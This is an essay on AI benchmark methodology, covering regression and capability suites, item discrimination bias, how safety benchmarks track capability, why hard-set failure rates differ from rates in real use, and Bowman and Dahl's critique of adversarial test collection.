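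Later models sometimes score worse than earlier ones. On the harder set, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives three earlier models perfect scores for extremism, but GPT-5.5 scores 92.5%. A builder who had dropped every prompt the earlier models passed would have had no extremism prompts left. The drop may be less serious than it looks, since OpenAI reports that most such declines were not statistically significant. It also traced a low score for hate to translation requests that don't violate its policies. But OpenAI could investigate these declines only because it had kept the prompts.

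One solution is to keep separate suites for separate purposes. A summary on Tessl of Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability suites from regression suites. Capability suites should start with low pass rates, while regression suites, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do, should have pass rates near 100%. When a capability suite becomes too easy, it "graduates" to the regression suite. Keeping the old items costs more than deleting them, but a developer could limit the cost by running the regression suite only before releases.

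### How much a perfect score proves

A perfect score on a mastery test is stronger evidence if the test is long. If a model passes all *n* randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Passing 300 prompts puts the rate below 1%, while passing 30 puts it only below 10%. Removing easy items to save money therefore weakens the claim the test can support.

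The calculation also requires a random sample from a defined set of possible items. Linn warns in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* that test developers can rarely define such a set completely, except for narrow skills such as arithmetic. Even then, the score supports only an estimate of how the person would do on the other items under the same conditions, and doesn't show what the person can do under different ones. For example, a model that refuses every harmful request in English might comply in another language.

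Nobody can list every harmful request, so builders of safety suites usually work from a list of topics. Linn recommends a check that the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed, in which two teams independently build their own tests from the same specification and the developer compares the results. If two suites built from the same list of topics produced different rankings or pass results for the same models, the list would be too vague.

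Builders of mastery tests also have to decide what score is good enough. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, notes that later developers weighted fixed standards and content description differently, and so reached different answers to Popham and Husek's questions. Popham thinks the description matters more. He also points out that only the interpretation of a score is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, so the same test can support both interpretations. A safety suite can therefore produce both a ranking and a pass mark, unless the builder selected its items in a way that makes one of them meaningless.

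### How the largest subject pushes out the others

Even when ranking is the purpose, selecting items by their correlation with the total favours whatever most of the suite measures. Suppose a suite has 90 mathematics items and 10 history items. Any two items from the same subject correlate at 0.2, and any two from different subjects at 0.05. If the items have equal variances, this is what a builder would find:

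| Comparison | Mathematics item | History item |
|---|---|---|
| With the rest of the 90–10 suite | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| With the rest of a 50–50 suite | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| With the other nine history items | – | 0.37 |

A threshold of 0.2 would delete all the history items from the first suite and none from the second, although the items are equally good in both. The builder can avoid this by calculating discrimination within each subject, or by setting a minimum number of items per subject before selecting.

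Items with low discrimination can also share a topic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports item-rest correlations for 30 scenarios about personal problems. The average was 0.61, but five scenarios fell below 0.2 and are listed as candidates for removal. Two of the five are about chronic loneliness, two about conflict in relationships and one about burnout. If all the models handle loneliness equally badly, removing those two scenarios would make the suite better at ranking models but hide a problem that users might care about.

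*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) made the opposite choice for a test of people's Python skills. It kept three of its eight items even though their correlations, 0.30 to 0.45, weren't statistically significant in a small pilot, because they covered themes that the other items missed. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) combined statistical selection with a content review, and warned that a benchmark can fit a statistical model well while covering too little of its subject.

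A quota protects only the topics the builder thought of. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool for finding gaps. It retrieves existing benchmark items relevant to a given use. A user can keep a skill such as writing code fixed, change only the programming language, and compare how many items the tool retrieves. The paper reports large differences between closely related uses.

Very high discrimination can also be a sign of a flawed item. Masters (1993), in *Undesirable Item Discrimination*, describes a German listening test for Dutch students, which the developer also gave to native speakers. One item separated the two groups unusually well. It used a conversation about German politics, which gave the German students an advantage unrelated to understanding the language. The developer deleted the item, but a rule that ranked items by discrimination would have placed it among the best. The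 same could happen with an item in an AI evaluation if its answer appears mainly in the training data of the strongest models.

One defense of selecting questions by discrimination is that a narrower suite may still rank models correctly, because scores in different fields are highly correlated. Epoch AI suggests that this could be because a general ability underlies all the scores, or because companies are working on every field at once. If the second explanation is right, a mathematics score predicts a history score only while companies keep improving both. A company that stopped working on history would keep its place in a ranking from a suite with no history questions.

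### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well benchmarks separate the concepts they are named after. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias. If the concepts are real and distinct, two bias benchmarks should rank models similarly, and a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark should agree less. The researchers excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer formats, leaving 48.

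Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently ranked models similarly. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often didn't, and some pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or unsafe content detection had correlations near or below zero. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks were more strongly correlated with capability rankings than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

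The researchers also fitted the Rasch model to pairs of benchmarks, first giving each AI model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They tested each version on held-out answers by measuring how often it assigned a higher probability of being correct to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one. The table shows how much separate abilities improved this measure.

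| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 1.1 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 1.6 |
| Ethics and any capability | 1.2 |
| Unsafe behaviour (reversed) and any capability | 1.6 |
| Two with the same safety concept | 3.2 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 6.2 |

A single ability therefore describes scores on an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark better than scores on a typical pair of safety benchmarks with the same name. Refusal and over-refusal stand out because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found.

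Choosing the items that best separate strong models from weak ones can mislead a builder, as happens with BBQ, a test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A builder who selected BBQ items this way could end up with a short test that measures reasoning very well but is labelled as a test of bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

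The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same concept did. Race and gender bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender bias scores from different benchmarks did.

These results don't show that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several parts that needn't go together. They assigned the concepts themselves, because many benchmarks define theirs vaguely, and they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on most benchmarks at once. But the patterns held for models released before and after October 2024. The study is good evidence that high discrimination doesn't show which skill an item measures.

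### Why a hard suite doesn't give a failure rate

Scores on suites built from failures are similarly hard to interpret. On the hard set in the GPT-5.5 card, 17.8% of the model's responses in the harassment category were unsafe. But in a sample meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of all the model's turns would be marked as potentially violating the harassment policy.

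Both figures can be right, because they have different denominators. The failure rate in use is the failure rate on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common that kind is. A hard suite measures only one of these rates. Suppose hard prompts make up 0.1% of use:

| | Failures on hard prompts | Failures on ordinary prompts | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Model Q | 20% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

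Q fails twice as often as the other model on the hard suite but half as often in use. A hard suite can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as misstate how often they fail.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. OpenAI created them by having other models attack earlier GPT models, and it says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. These older models are at the same disadvantage as a filter model, which makes the improvement from them to GPT-6 Astra look larger than it is.

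OpenAI warns in both cards that error rates on its hard sets don't represent average traffic. Such warnings help, but a full account of the selection rule would also give the size of the original pool, the models whose failures were used to select items, and the share of items that survived. Even with those details, readers couldn't tell how a model other than those would score on the whole pool.

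To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, the builder has to score a random sample as well as the selected items. OpenAI, for example, estimated violation rates in its traffic by taking recent conversations with GPT-5.4, having GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelling the replies automatically. It calls the method experimental and says that some estimates have significant biases. It expects the true rate of violations to be lower because the test leaves out its other safeguards.

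A random sample is a poor way to study rare failures, though. At a rate of 0.056%, 10,000 random turns would contain about six harassment failures, too few to reliably distinguish the model from one that fails half as often. The hard set provides many more failures for the same money, so a developer has good reasons to use both.

### Bowman and Dahl against adversarial collection

Bowman and Dahl (2021) made the best-known case against adversarial suites in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They agreed that the benchmarks of the time were saturated and full of superficial cues, but argued that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any imperfect model would score zero on a benchmark made only of items it gets wrong, so a low score doesn't show that the benchmark is good.

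They also raised two specific objections. First, a new model can get the highest score on an adversarial suite by making different mistakes from the filter model, even if it makes just as many. A developer could aim for this by avoiding the filter model's training data. Second, because the filter removes whatever its model already does well, the suite may no longer cover skills that the task requires. Later experiments by Phang and colleagues and by Li support the first objection, at least for models related to the filter model.

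Bowman and Dahl wanted builders to fix the underlying faults in benchmarks instead. They argued that a benchmark should cover the full range of the task, have reliable answer keys, contain enough items to detect real differences between models, and not reward social bias. They suggested letting experts add items where crowdworkers had left gaps.

The third requirement is expensive to meet when models are strong. Bowman and Dahl say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The standard error formula from the opening section gives a factor of only about 12, which is still large. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 simple items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. The same number of expert questions would cost $100 million at $200 each, the average prize money per question in Humanity's Last Exam.

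*Adversarial NLI* had already given some reasons for collecting items adversarially. The people who wrote its items were good at finding weaknesses in the models, and models trained on the items set records on older benchmarks, so they had learned something generally useful from them. This is a good argument for adversarial training data but a weaker one for adversarial tests, since an item can be useful for training and still give an unfair comparison. The suite was also intended to challenge future models, and Bowman and Dahl's objection about coverage doesn't rule that out.

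Bowman and Dahl themselves proposed holding periodic adversarial competitions and using an ordinary benchmark in between. In these competitions, testers try to find valid failures in several systems and compare how hard this is for each. If testers need 10 attempts on average to make one model fail and 40 for another, the second is more robust against those testers. No model is tested on items chosen because another model failed them, so none has the filter model's disadvantage.

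They also recommended publishing extra test sets for social bias beside the main score, but had seen how easily researchers ignore them. SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, required everyone who submitted a model to run a gender bias test. Most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left out the bias result.
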